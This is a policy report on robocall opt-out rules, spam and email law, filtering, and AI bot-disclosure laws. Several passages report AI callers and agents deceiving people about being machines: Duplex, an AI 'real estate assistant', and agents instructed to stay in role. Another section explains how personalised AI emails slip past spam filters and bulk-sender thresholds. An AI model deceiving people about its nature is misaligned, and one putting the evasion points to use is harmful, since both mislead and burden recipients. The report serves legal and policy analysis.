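Companies' main argument against "revoke all" was that it did not match what people meant by "stop". REACH (2026), a group representing businesses that find customers for other companies, called it "Nuclear Revocation" and argued that someone who texts "STOP" about a debt does not expect the company to lose the right to phone them or send order confirmations. The American Bankers Association (ABA, 2026) cited a survey in which 62% of respondents worried that the rule would stop all messages from their bank, including fraud alerts. The question was about a danger that bankers had been warning about, so the answers are weak evidence of what customers mean by "stop".

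Companies also objected to "any reasonable means" because employees had to read unusual replies one by one, which was slow and expensive. RILA, which represents large retailers, wanted only the listed standard words to count in a text (RILA, 2026). Energy companies suspected some recipients of avoiding the standard words so that a computer would miss the request and they could sue.

Consumer groups had earlier pressed for a stronger right. Saunders and Carter (2023), writing for the NCLC and other organisations, argued that every prerecorded call and covered text should include an automated way to refuse. When banks asked for looser rules, Crotty and Saunders (2025), also of the NCLC, urged the FCC to seek public comment first and keep the principle of prior consent.

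But they agreed with the companies that people might want fraud alerts without payment reminders. The NCLC would let a refusal cover only one type of message if the message clearly explained this and gave people an automated way to refuse everything. It would also accept an exclusive method of refusal if it was easy, automated and clearly disclosed. In June 2026 the NCLC, the ABA and a debt collectors' association sent the FCC a joint proposal. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that it included both the exclusive method and a way to refuse all messages that require consent.

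### The order of 30 September 2026

Under the FCC's draft order of 9 September 2026, a caller may name one or more of the three listed methods as the only ways to withdraw consent. The caller must disclose these methods clearly in the call or text, and may then ignore requests made in any other way. A caller that names no method must still accept any reasonable one. Callers may also treat a refusal of an informational message as applying only to that category. A refusal of an advertisement still ends all advertising robocalls from that company.

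The commission adopted the order 3–0 on 30 September, according to Gayed's *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026) quotes the final wording, which keeps both main changes from the draft. Both took effect on 25 November.

| Rule | How a person may refuse | What "stop" in reply to a payment reminder ends |
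|---|---|---|
| 2015 ruling | Any reasonable manner | Texts about payments only, on REACH's reading |
| 2024 rule | Any reasonable manner, including three listed methods | All robocalls from the company that require consent (never in force) |
| 2026 rule | The listed method or methods that the caller names; otherwise any reasonable manner | Payment reminders only, if the caller chooses to read it that way |

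Consumer groups did not get everything they had asked for in return. The FCC only sought further comment on the "refuse everything" option, partly because REACH had objected to the burden. The draft also contained no duty to tell people which messages their refusal would stop. The FCC had criticised "revoke all" because people might not realise they were stopping every message. Under the new rule, people who want to stop every message may unknowingly stop only one kind, which benefits the sender.

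The rule text does not define a category either. A bank might put all messages about a loan into one category or divide them into five, in which case the customer may have to refuse five times. The FCC considered the burden of repeated requests minimal. That is plausible for a bank with a few kinds of message, but less so for an AI agent that can find a new reason to write every day.

The case for an exclusive opt-out method is also weaker for AI agents. Companies wanted one because their software recognised "stop" but not "please leave me alone", so employees had to handle replies like the second. A language model can recognise both, and an operator whose agent can write personal letters can hardly argue that it cannot understand a refusal in ordinary words. A standard word or link would still be useful as an addition, since it works even when the model misreads a reply.

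Ten business days is also longer than software should need to act on a refusal. The FCC has asked whether to shorten the limit to seven, as the joint proposal suggested, and some callers already have to act faster. Banks may send fraud alerts to mobile phones without consent, but they may send no more than three messages per incident over three days and must honour a refusal immediately. The exemption shows how a rule can permit useful unsolicited messages without permitting others, by limiting their purpose and number and requiring the sender to stop when told.

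The FCC is also considering when related businesses should count as one caller. Under the joint proposal, a division that obtains its own consent and always uses its own name would be a separate caller, so a refusal given to it would not apply to the rest of the company. If the same principle applied to AI agents, an operator could give each agent its own name and require people to refuse each one separately.

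Replies to comments on these questions are due by 28 December 2026. Under *McLaughlin*, callers who rely on an exclusive opt-out method face some risk whatever the FCC decides, because the statute still requires consent. A judge may find that a person who plainly told a company to stop calling no longer consents, even if they used the wrong word.

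## How email law and spam filtering developed, 2002 to 2025

The email laws of the early 2000s depend on the purpose of the message. They cover marketing whether a person or a program sends it, whereas telephone law depends largely on whether a machine makes the call. The European Union required consent before the first email, while the United States let companies send email until the recipient objected. Neither approach stopped spam, but mailbox providers, the companies that run people's inboxes, hid most of it with filters and later set their own rules for senders.

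### The European opt-in rule

Article 13 of the European Union's *Directive 2002/58/EC* (2002), usually called the ePrivacy Directive, allows direct marketing by email only to people who have consented beforehand. Even a single marketing email needs consent, and the definition of electronic mail includes text messages. Member states had to pass their own laws implementing the directive by 31 October 2003.

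As an exception, a business that obtained someone's email address while selling them something may use it to advertise its own similar products. It must offer an easy, free way to refuse, both when it collects the address and in every message. For example, a bookshop may email its customers about new books, but may not give their addresses to a travel agency.

The consent rule protects individuals. The directive requires member states only to ensure that the legitimate interests of companies that receive marketing are "sufficiently protected", and countries have done this differently. Germany also requires consent for advertising emails to businesses. The United Kingdom, whose rules date from its EU membership, does not require consent when the recipient is a company.

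Under Article 13, marketing emails may not hide on whose behalf they are sent, and must give a valid address for requests to stop. Anyone harmed by a breach, including an email provider, must be able to sue. But the article sets no fixed sum per message, unlike the $500 per call in US telephone law, so a person who has lost a minute to an unwanted email has little reason to go to court.

### The US opt-out rule

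In the *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003*, Congress chose an opt-out rule, which let businesses send people commercial email until they asked not to receive it. Congress estimated that unsolicited commercial messages made up over half of all email, up from 7% in 2001, but it also valued email as a cheap way for businesses to find customers. The Act overrode most state laws on commercial email, including a California opt-in law that was about to take effect.

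An email is commercial if its primary purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service. The FTC's guide for businesses illustrates the test with two emails that share the subject line "Your Account Statement". The first begins with details of a shipment and ends with a line about new products, so it is probably not commercial. The second begins with special offers and mentions the order only at the end, so it probably is. The Act covers single emails as well as bulk mailings, including those sent to businesses. Most of its duties do not apply to messages about an existing transaction, and none apply to other emails that promote nothing.

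Congress gave different duties to those who "initiate" a commercial email and to its "sender". A person initiates an email by originating or transmitting it, or by paying or inducing someone else to do so. Several people may initiate the same email. A company that only carries the email does not initiate it if someone else chose the recipients. The sender is an initiator whose own product the email promotes. If a shop hires a marketing firm to send an email promoting the shop's products, both initiate the email, but only the shop is the sender. A division of a company counts as a separate sender if it presents itself under its own name throughout the message.

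Anyone who initiates a commercial email must give truthful information about its origin, use an honest subject line and include a valid postal address. The email must be recognisable as an advertisement unless the recipient agreed to receive it. It must also explain how to refuse further emails, and the method must work for at least 30 days. Once a recipient refuses, the sender has ten business days to stop and may not sell or pass on the person's address. According to the FTC, a sender may not charge a fee for opting out or require more than one reply or a visit to one web page.

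A sender may let people choose which kinds of email to refuse, but it must include an option to refuse all of its marketing. The FCC's 2026 rule for robocalls does not require an option to refuse everything.

Recipients cannot sue under the Act. It is enforced by the FTC, other federal regulators, state attorneys general and internet access providers. States can claim up to $250 per email, and providers up to $25, or $100 if the email falsified its origin. For most violations, the total is capped at $2 million for a state and $1 million for a provider, though a court may triple the award in serious cases. A state or provider suing over a missing opt-out must also show a pattern of violations. For 10,000 emails without an opt-out, a provider could claim up to $250,000 before any tripling, compared with at least $5 million for 10,000 unlawful texts under telephone law.

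The FTC can seek up to $53,088 per email, but in practice its penalties have been much smaller. The largest was $2.95 million, against the security camera company Verkada in August 2024, according to Adaptive Security's *CAN-SPAM Act Requirements* (2026). That equals the maximum penalty for about 56 emails.

### Canada's stricter opt-in rule

Canada's anti-spam law came into force on 1 July 2014. It covers a message if even one of its purposes is to encourage commercial activity, and it protects businesses as well as individuals. The sender has to prove that it had consent. An email asking for consent to send advertising is itself a commercial message, so a company without consent cannot email someone to ask for it.

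The law accepts implied consent for two years after a purchase and six months after an enquiry. A sender may also write to someone who has published their address without a notice refusing unsolicited messages, if the message is relevant to that person's work. This exception lets a supplier write to a purchasing manager, but an AI agent that reads thousands of staff pages could find a relevant reason to write to a great many people.

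| | European Union | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent before first email | Yes, except for existing customers | No | Yes, express or implied |
| Messages covered | Direct marketing | Primary purpose is commercial | Any commercial purpose |
| Companies as recipients | Each country decides | Same rule as for individuals | Same rule as for individuals |
| Time limit for honouring a refusal | None in Article 13 | Ten business days | Ten business days |
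| Can recipients sue? | Yes | No | No |

Canadian regulators can impose penalties of up to C$10 million on an organisation. Recipients were due to gain a right to sue in 2017, but the government suspended that right shortly before it took effect.

### Why the FTC rejected a do-not-email registry

Americans had signed up for the Do Not Call Registry in large numbers, so Congress asked the FTC to plan a similar list for email. The commission advised against the list in *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004). It expected the list to have no effect on spam at best and to increase spam at worst.

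The main danger was that a list of people who did not want spam would also be a list of working email addresses. Telephone numbers had always been easy to find, since most were in directories and a machine could dial the rest in sequence. But there was no directory of email addresses, and guessing them was inefficient because filters blocked senders whose messages kept bouncing. The FTC calculated that 300 million working addresses would be worth $3 million even at one cent each. Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, said it would tell its 42 million subscribers not to sign up if marketers received copies of the list.

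Keeping the list secret would not have solved the problem. If marketers had to send their own lists to the FTC and get them back with the registered addresses removed, a spammer could submit a million guesses, get 900,000 back, and know that the missing 100,000 belonged to real people. The FTC also considered storing each address as a hash, a code that a computer can calculate from the address but cannot easily turn back into it. But anyone with access to the hashes could hash their own guesses and look for matches.

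The FTC examined two other designs for the registry. The first, a list of whole domains (the part of an address after the @ sign), would reveal nothing secret, but spammers would ignore it. Under the second, marketers would send their emails to an approved service, which would deliver them only to unregistered addresses. The FTC (2004) warned that this might devastate the email system.

The National Consumers League disagreed about the danger of misuse. It expected spammers to leave registered people alone because those people were the least likely to buy anything and the penalties would be high. That argument is stronger for telemarketers, who pay staff to make calls and can be traced, but most spammers were anonymous, and one more email cost them almost nothing.

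The commission therefore wanted engineers to create a way to verify where an email came from before anyone reconsidered a registry. It took the same view of charging senders, which would have needed even larger changes to the email system. A list of people who do not want email from AI agents would have the same weakness, although it would reveal less about people who already publish their addresses on their websites.

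### What spam earned and what it cost

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured how often spam leads to a sale by infiltrating the Storm botnet, a network of computers that criminals had taken over without the owners' knowledge. These computers fetched their instructions through relays, eight of which the researchers ran. The researchers replaced the links in some of the spam with links to their own copy of an online pharmacy, which recorded when someone clicked "Checkout" and then showed an error page. The botnet would have sent the emails anyway, so the experiment did not create more spam.

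| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number | Share of addresses targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Emails accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.0000081% |

The conversion rate is the number of sales divided by the number of emails:

28 ÷ 347,590,389 ≈ 0.000000081, or one sale per 12.4 million emails

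The 28 orders were worth $2,731.88 over 26 days. Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the botnet, which would put the whole campaign's revenue at about $3.5 million a year if it ran continuously. They warned against applying their rate to other spam, and they could not confirm that all 28 people would have paid.

At a market price of just under $80 per million, hiring someone to send that many emails would have cost over $25,000, about nine times what the orders were worth. The researchers therefore suspected that Storm's owners were running the pharmacy campaign themselves. The profits may have been small enough that a modest extra cost would have mattered.

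*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) examined which part of their business spammers would find hardest to replace. The researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months and made more than 100 purchases of medicines, imitation luxury goods and software. One order for pills involved a Russian web address, computers in China, Brazil and Turkey, a bank in Azerbaijan and a supplier in India.

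Spammers could quickly replace their web addresses and hosting. A new address cost under $1 in bulk, and thousands of companies could host a site. But three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in a study by Levchenko and colleagues. Opening an account with another bank took days or weeks, and few banks would accept such business. The researchers suggested that American banks refuse card payments to the banks that served spammers. Refusing payments could work against an AI agent that sells something, but not against one that only sends thank-you letters.

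In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American businesses and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Society therefore lost about $100 for every dollar of revenue, and the true ratio may be higher because the cost estimate covers only the United States. The costs would also have been far higher if companies had not already spent money on filtering.

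### How filters and sender authentication work

A mail server can refuse an email because the computer that sent it is on a blocklist. If it accepts the email, a filter examines the content. The programmer Paul Graham popularised one method in 2002. The filter learns from sorted mail how likely an email is to be spam if it contains a particular word. It then combines the probabilities for several words, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

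P(spam) = *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ ÷ [*p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)]

If an email contains two words with spam probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the combined probability that it is spam is 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.02), or about 97%. Adding a word that is rare in spam, with a spam probability of 0.1, lowers the combined probability to 80%. Spammers therefore padded their messages with harmless words. The Storm botnet also generated a different version of its template for every recipient.

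Modern filters use many more signals, including the sender's reputation and reports from users. Large providers have an advantage because one user's report can protect millions of others. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) describes a game of cat and mouse between spammers and filters, in which spammers also try to exploit user reports by casting false votes that their messages are not spam.

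A sender's reputation is useful only if others cannot borrow its name. The original email system let a sender put any address in the "From" line, as if writing a false return address on an envelope. Engineers developed three checks to prevent this, all of which use the domain name system, the public directory that computers consult to find one another. For example, a mail server may receive an email that appears to come from a bank:

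1. **SPF (Sender Policy Framework).** The bank publishes a list of the computers that may send its email. The server checks whether the computer that delivered the email is on the list for the domain in the technical return address, which readers do not normally see. This check often fails when someone forwards an email, because the forwarding computer is not on the list.
2. **DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail).** The bank's mail server adds a digital signature that it calculates from the email's content and a secret key. The receiving server looks up the matching public key and checks the signature. If someone has altered the signed parts, the check fails.
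3. **DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance).** A spammer could pass the first two checks with a domain of their own and still show the bank's name in the "From" line. DMARC requires at least one successful check to match the domain that the reader sees. The bank also publishes what it wants servers to do with emails that fail: deliver them as usual, treat them as suspicious or reject them.

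These checks make it harder to impersonate a bank, but a spammer can buy a new domain and pass all three. They also identify only the domain, so if a hosting platform lets thousands of AI agents send from its own domain, a successful check shows that the email came from the platform but not which operator's agent wrote it.

### The 2024 rules for bulk senders

For years, many legitimate senders did not set up all three checks. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that they would require the checks from February 2024. Google's stricter rules apply to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more emails a day to personal Gmail accounts, counting all emails from the same main domain together. Yahoo applies similar rules but does not publish a threshold.

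Bulk senders must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC. They must also keep the share of delivered emails that users report as spam below 0.3%, and Google recommends staying under 0.1%. If all 5,000 of a sender's emails reach the inbox, 15 complaints reach the limit. If a company breaks the rules, its emails may go to the spam folder or be refused.

Marketing emails from bulk senders must also offer one-click unsubscribe. The sender puts a web address in the email's header, and the mail program shows an "Unsubscribe" button next to the sender's name. When the user clicks it, the provider sends a request to that address, without the user having to log in or fill in a form. The sender must stop emailing the user within two days, compared with ten business days under the CAN-SPAM Act.

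Google reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%. This shows that senders complied with the technical requirements, but some may have authenticated mail that people still did not want. In May 2025, Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for those who send large volumes of mail to its consumer email services.

### How much the law achieved

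The law did little to reduce the amount of spam. Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate of over 120 billion spam messages a day in 2008, five years after Congress and the EU's member states legislated. The Storm botnet's operators were already breaking computer crime laws, so they were unlikely to obey a rule requiring a postal address. Brunton's *Spam* describes how filters and the new laws together pushed spammers towards automated criminal networks after 2003.

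Filters were much more effective. In the pharmacy campaign, about one in 15,000 emails to the researchers' Gmail test accounts reached the inbox, and none did at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' department, with slightly relaxed settings, let through about one in 760. Many smaller domains seemed to have no effective protection. Users in the United States, which had a weaker law, were also less likely to click on Storm's spam than users in any other country the researchers compared. The researchers attributed most of the differences between countries to filtering and to how much people knew about spam.

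The laws had more influence on companies that could be identified and located. A working unsubscribe link is now normal in commercial email, even though marketers would earn more in the short term by leaving it out. Email providers could build their one-click unsubscribe button on this practice, which the law had already made standard. Some enforcement against spammers also helped. Conversable Economist reports that worldwide email traffic fell by a third after one large spammer was removed in 2009.

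Mailbox providers have probably done the most to keep inboxes usable, though legislators have probably had more influence on how legitimate marketers behave. Providers can block spam without finding the sender, proving a violation or going to court in another country. But this lets a few companies decide which email most people see. Reiley and Rao argued in an earlier version of their paper that economies of scale in fighting spam had helped concentrate email among a few providers. Small senders whose emails go to spam folders often have no practical way to appeal.

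### When AI writes each message

Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda estimated how much spam was written by AI. They trained detection software on emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which were almost certainly written by people, and on AI-written versions of them. By April 2025, the software classified about 51% of the spam in their sample as AI-generated. The share was about 14% for emails in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment.

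The software cannot reliably distinguish an email that AI wrote from one that AI only polished, so these figures are approximate. The sample contained only emails that Barracuda's systems had already identified as malicious or unwanted, so it shows that spammers use AI, but not that AI helps them get past filters. Much of this spam is still bulk mail with better grammar, and filters can recognise its links, domains and the computers that send it.

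An email that an AI agent writes for one person contains fewer signs of spam for a filter to detect. It may contain no link, share no sentences with other emails and mention the recipient's work. If the agent uses an ordinary Gmail account, the email also passes the authentication checks and benefits from Google's reputation. The account that wrote to Rob Pike had sent 59 emails in total, far below the bulk sender threshold of 5,000 a day. An operator could send the 10,000 emails in the earlier example over three days and stay below that threshold each day.

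Complaint rates are also less informative for small senders. One complaint about 20 messages is a rate of 5%, but it may come from an irritable reader. By the time there are enough complaints to judge the sender reliably, the agent may have finished its task or moved to another account.

Cost still limits selling by email somewhat. At the prices used earlier, a small model writes a million personalised emails for $500, over six times what Storm's competitors charged to deliver a million. Suppose an operator earns $50 per sale, about half the value of an average order in the pharmacy study. It then needs one sale per 100,000 emails to pay for the writing, which is more than 120 times Storm's rate. But printed advertising letters had an average response rate of 2.15%, according to figures that Kanich and colleagues cite, so a well-targeted personal email could easily be profitable. An operator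 who is not selling anything can continue without getting any replies.

Providers can still look for unusual behaviour, such as a new account that writes only to strangers and rarely gets an answer. The agent's own email provider is best placed to notice this, because if the agent sends 10,000 emails to researchers at 2,000 universities, each university receives only five on average.

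## When a machine must say that it is a machine, 2018 to 2026

The telephone and email laws described so far require many senders to identify themselves, but not to disclose that a machine is calling or writing. In 1991 Congress had little reason to require this disclosure, because anyone who picked up the phone could hear that a recording was playing. By 2018 software could hold a short phone conversation without the other person noticing that it was software.

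### Google Duplex and a promise to disclose

In May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of a new assistant called Duplex at the company's developer conference. Duplex phoned a hair salon and a restaurant for a customer, in a voice that hesitated like a person's, and the people who answered apparently did not know they were talking to software. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci found it "horrifying" that the audience had cheered (Meyer, 2018, *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex’s Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*). Within days Google said the demonstration was an early one and that it would build disclosure into the product.

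Google did not keep this promise consistently at first. In a promotional video that June, Duplex introduced itself as the Google Assistant and said the call was automated. But The Verge (2018) reported that in an early real call that November, Duplex told a restaurant only "I'm calling from Google, so the call may be recorded", without disclosing that the caller was a machine. The letter that Kgomo received from an iLands agent disclosed that it came from a machine but did not name the company.

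The salon had no obvious reason to mind the call itself, which brought it a customer. Critics objected to the deception, and disclosing at the start of the call that the caller was a machine would have answered their objection.

### California's bot law, element by element

California was the first US state to require some bots to disclose what they are. The governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) four months after the Duplex demonstration, and it took effect on 1 July 2019. Someone breaks this law only if all of the following are true:

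- They use a bot, which the law defines as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or nearly all, not the result of a person.
- The bot communicates online with a person in California. "Online" means on a public-facing website or application, such as a social network.
- They intend to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity.
- Their purpose is to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the message.
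- They do this to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote.

Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses that they are using a bot is not liable under the law. The law places no duty on web hosts, internet providers or the operators of large online platforms.

The law would not have covered Duplex's calls, because a telephone call is not "online" in this sense. It would not have covered the thank-you letter to Rob Pike either, because the letter sold nothing and concerned no election. Schwartz (2019) similarly noted that the law leaves bots that provide a public service largely unaffected. The law might not cover even a sales email from an AI agent, since a court would have to decide whether a private inbox counts as a public-facing application.

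The intent requirement is the hardest to apply to AI agents. An operator who tells an agent to pose as a salesman called Dave clearly means to mislead. If another operator gives no instructions on the subject, the agent may still sign its emails "Dave" because most sales emails in its training data end with a person's name. Recipients are equally deceived in both cases, but the second operator did not intend to deceive them.

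California's bot law contains no penalty of its own and gives recipients no right to sue. Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) predicted that regulators and plaintiffs would try the state's general law on unfair competition instead. The bot law seems to have produced no prominent judgment or settlement. This is unsurprising, since DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) observes that the required intent and purpose may often be hard to prove. Some companies may have added a disclosure because of the law, but court cases would not show this.

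A bill to revise it, AB 410, passed the California Assembly in June 2025. A Senate committee shelved it on 29 August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

### What other states have required since

Other states wrote their own disclosure rules for commercial bots, and several avoided California's requirement of intent. DLA Piper compares five of them.

| State | Contact covered | When the sender must disclose |
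|---|---|---|
| Maine | Any trade or commerce with a consumer | If the consumer may be misled into thinking the bot is human |
| New Jersey | Sale or advertising of merchandise or real estate | At the start |
| California | Online contact to encourage a sale or influence a vote | If the sender intends to deceive |
| Colorado (AI Act, as passed) | Decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing | Unless the use of AI is obvious |
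| Utah | Consumer transactions | If the consumer asks |

Maine's law is the most useful to a recipient because it covers AI voices as well as chat and does not require proof that the bot misled or harmed a consumer. Utah adds a stricter duty for licensed professionals, who must disclose at the start when they use generative AI in high-risk dealings with a client.

A duty to answer honestly when asked only helps people who already suspect something. In May 2026 a radio host in Brisbane, Australia, described a call from a "real estate assistant" named Daniel. It took her several minutes to realise that she was talking to an AI, and a disclosure at the start would have saved her that time. ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) quotes the researcher Jean Burgess, who explained that an operator can instruct such a system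 to stay in its role and steer the conversation back to the sale. Even a direct question may therefore not get a straight answer.

California also changed its telephone law in 2024. Under the older rule, a machine that dials numbers may play a recorded message only after a live person has introduced the call. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2905* (2024) requires that person to disclose when the message uses an artificial voice. A caller who complies needs a person on every call, which removes most of the savings from using a machine. It is less clear how the rule applies to an AI agent that makes up its sentences during the conversation, because such an agent plays no recorded message.

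Most of the recent legislation concerns "companion" chatbots, which people talk to for company or emotional support. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve states with such laws by September 2026, three of them already in effect. All twelve require disclosure. Washington's law goes furthest, because it also requires providers to stop their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user. Several other states forbid such claims only to minors. In October 2026, New York added a ban on a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to someone under 18, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

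These laws will rarely help a stranger who gets an email from an AI agent. They were written for people who have opened an app and started talking, and most apply only to bots that keep up a relationship over several conversations. Five states have broader wording that covers any bot simulating human conversation, but they too exempt bots used for business purposes. State legislators clearly want machines to identify themselves as machines, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states.

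Where no specific law applies, a company may still have to disclose that it is using a chatbot under the general ban on deceptive business practices, which the FTC enforces. According to DLA Piper, this duty arises when the consumer does not expect a chatbot and its presence is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's decision about a product. This covers much selling by email or phone, but not thank-you letters.

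### The New Hampshire robocall and the FCC's ruling

In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a robocall that used AI to imitate President Joe Biden's voice. It suggested that they skip the primary and "save" their votes for the general election. The political consultant behind the call said he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI.

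In February 2024 the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, so the older rules on consent and on naming the caller apply to them. Sales calls that use these voices must also offer an automated way to opt out throughout the call.

None of this requires the caller to mention AI. A bank can comply with the ruling while its customer believes a person is on the line. For example, a customer who agreed years ago to prerecorded calls may now hear a fluent, friendly voice that gives the bank's name and sounds like an employee.

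The New Hampshire case is a weak argument for a duty to disclose, since someone who imitates the president to mislead voters will not comply with one. The penalties had more to do with caller ID. The FCC fined the consultant $6 million for displaying a false number, and Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million for failing to follow the rules on authenticating callers. A jury acquitted the consultant of voter suppression. A disclosure rule is aimed at companies such as the bank, which want to obey the law but will disclose only what it requires.

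### The unfinished federal rule

The FCC proposed a disclosure rule for AI-generated calls in August 2024 and published it in the Federal Register that September. The proposal would define an AI-generated call as an outgoing call that uses computational technology to produce a voice or text for the person called. The definition would exclude systems that answer incoming calls, such as a company's automated helpline.

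When asking people to agree to automated calls, callers would have to explain that these may include AI-generated calls. They would also have to disclose the use of an AI voice at the start of every call that has one. For autodialled texts with AI-generated content, senders would have to give the explanation when asking for consent.

The commission also asked whether a special tone or an icon on the phone's screen could replace the spoken sentence. It asked whether people should be able to refuse AI calls while still receiving a company's other robocalls, but worried that this choice might force people to opt out several times. Many large callers already had consent from millions of customers, so the commission asked whether the new wording should apply only to future agreements.

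One exemption would have let people with a speech or hearing disability use an artificial voice to make their own calls without getting consent or giving the usual identification, provided the call contained no advertising. The exemption is easy to defend because a person decides to make the call and chooses the words. It also suggests that recipients need to know whether a person is behind the call, and the sound of the voice is at most a clue to that.

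The disclosure proposal had still not become a rule by May 2026, according to Softcery's *US Voice AI Regulations 2026* (2026). The FCC's 30 September order dealt with opt-outs and fraud alerts instead. Brendan Carr, now the FCC's chairman, voted for the disclosure proposal in 2024 (RCR Wireless, 2024), so his views on AI calls alone do not explain the delay. Under him the commission has put more work into showing who is calling. *Look Who's Calling* (Hutnik and Wainwright, 2025) describes an October 2025 proposal to make phone companies pass on a verified caller name when a number is unlikely to be false. That proposal would also loosen the rule on which telephone number an artificial-voice message must give.

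If the FCC returns to the disclosure proposal, the part about consent looks more vulnerable to legal challenge than the part requiring disclosure at the start of a call. A federal appeals court struck down the FCC's "one-to-one" rule because it added conditions to consent. Disclosure at the start of a call adds no such conditions and resembles the existing duty to give the caller's name.

Congress could settle the matter by statute. The Quashing Unwanted and Interruptive Electronic Telecommunications (QUIET) Act, H.R. 1027, would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to imitate a human. It would also double the maximum penalties for certain violations in which someone uses AI to impersonate a person or organisation in order to defraud or cause harm. Another bill, H.R. 334, would apply the standards for recorded messages to AI-generated ones, so callers would have to identify themselves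 and free the line within five seconds after the recipient hangs up. Neither bill had got beyond introduction by May 2026, when the Congressional Research Service noted that this Congress had held no hearings on robocalls. Both will lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

The petition to let political groups robocall mobile phones without consent has also stalled. It would allow AI voices, including live conversations run by a language model, with an opt-out and a limit of three calls per person in 30 days. The FCC stopped taking comments on 19 October, and a spokesperson said the agency had no plans to issue an order, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026).

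### Experiments on what disclosure does

Companies have a commercial reason to resist disclosure, and a field experiment from the time of Duplex measured it. For *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues worked with a financial company that was phoning more than 6,200 customers with an offer. They randomly assigned customers to a human caller or a chatbot with a synthetic voice, and varied whether and when the chatbot disclosed that it was a machine. The calls followed a tight script, so the person and the machine said much the same things.

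The chatbot sold as much as the company's proficient employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones when it did not say it was a machine. Disclosing this before the conversation cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and judged it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, though it performed the same. The drop was smaller if the disclosure came late in the call or if the customer had dealt with chatbots before.

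*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of cooperation in which almost 700 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better if both cooperate. Each participant played with a person or a bot, and the researchers either told them truthfully which it was or lied. This design separates the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of what participants were told about the partner.

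People cooperated more with bots they believed were human than with real humans. This advantage disappeared when participants knew they were playing with a bot, and their mistrust persisted even after many rounds with a cooperative partner. People who distrusted the bot also earned less than they would have through mutual cooperation.

Both experiments predate ChatGPT, and newer results are less consistent. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written it and another that a human policy expert had, and they gave a third group no label. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference.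 About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, so the result wasn't due to people ignoring or doubting the label.

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found across thirteen experiments that professors, analysts, investment funds and others earned less trust when they disclosed using AI for a task. Trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, but it fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI.

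A label also affects how people judge sympathetic messages. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote sympathetic replies to people's accounts of emotional experiences, and the researchers attributed the replies to either a human or an AI. Participants found the same replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them.

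These results are compatible, because a label matters more when the value of a message depends on who sent it. A reader can weigh an argument about college sport without knowing who wrote it. Sympathy or thanks is valuable largely because somebody felt it, so a label removes much of its value. The loan offer lies in between, because a customer relies partly on the terms and partly on the person explaining them. The 2019 figure of 80% therefore should not be applied to every message an AI agent might send. It may also be out of date for sales calls, because experience with chatbots softened the effect and people now have far more of it. Only a new field experiment with present-day voices could show how much the effect has changed.

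### Whether honest senders should bear the cost

If disclosing that a caller is a machine reduces sales, a company that discloses voluntarily loses business to one that doesn't. Suppose 1,000 undisclosed calls produce 50 sales. If disclosure cuts sales by 80%, 1,000 disclosed calls produce 10, and the company needs 5,000 calls to make 50 sales. Machine calls are cheap, so it may well make them. Disclosure could then increase the number of interruptions, much as better spam filters once led spammers to send more messages.

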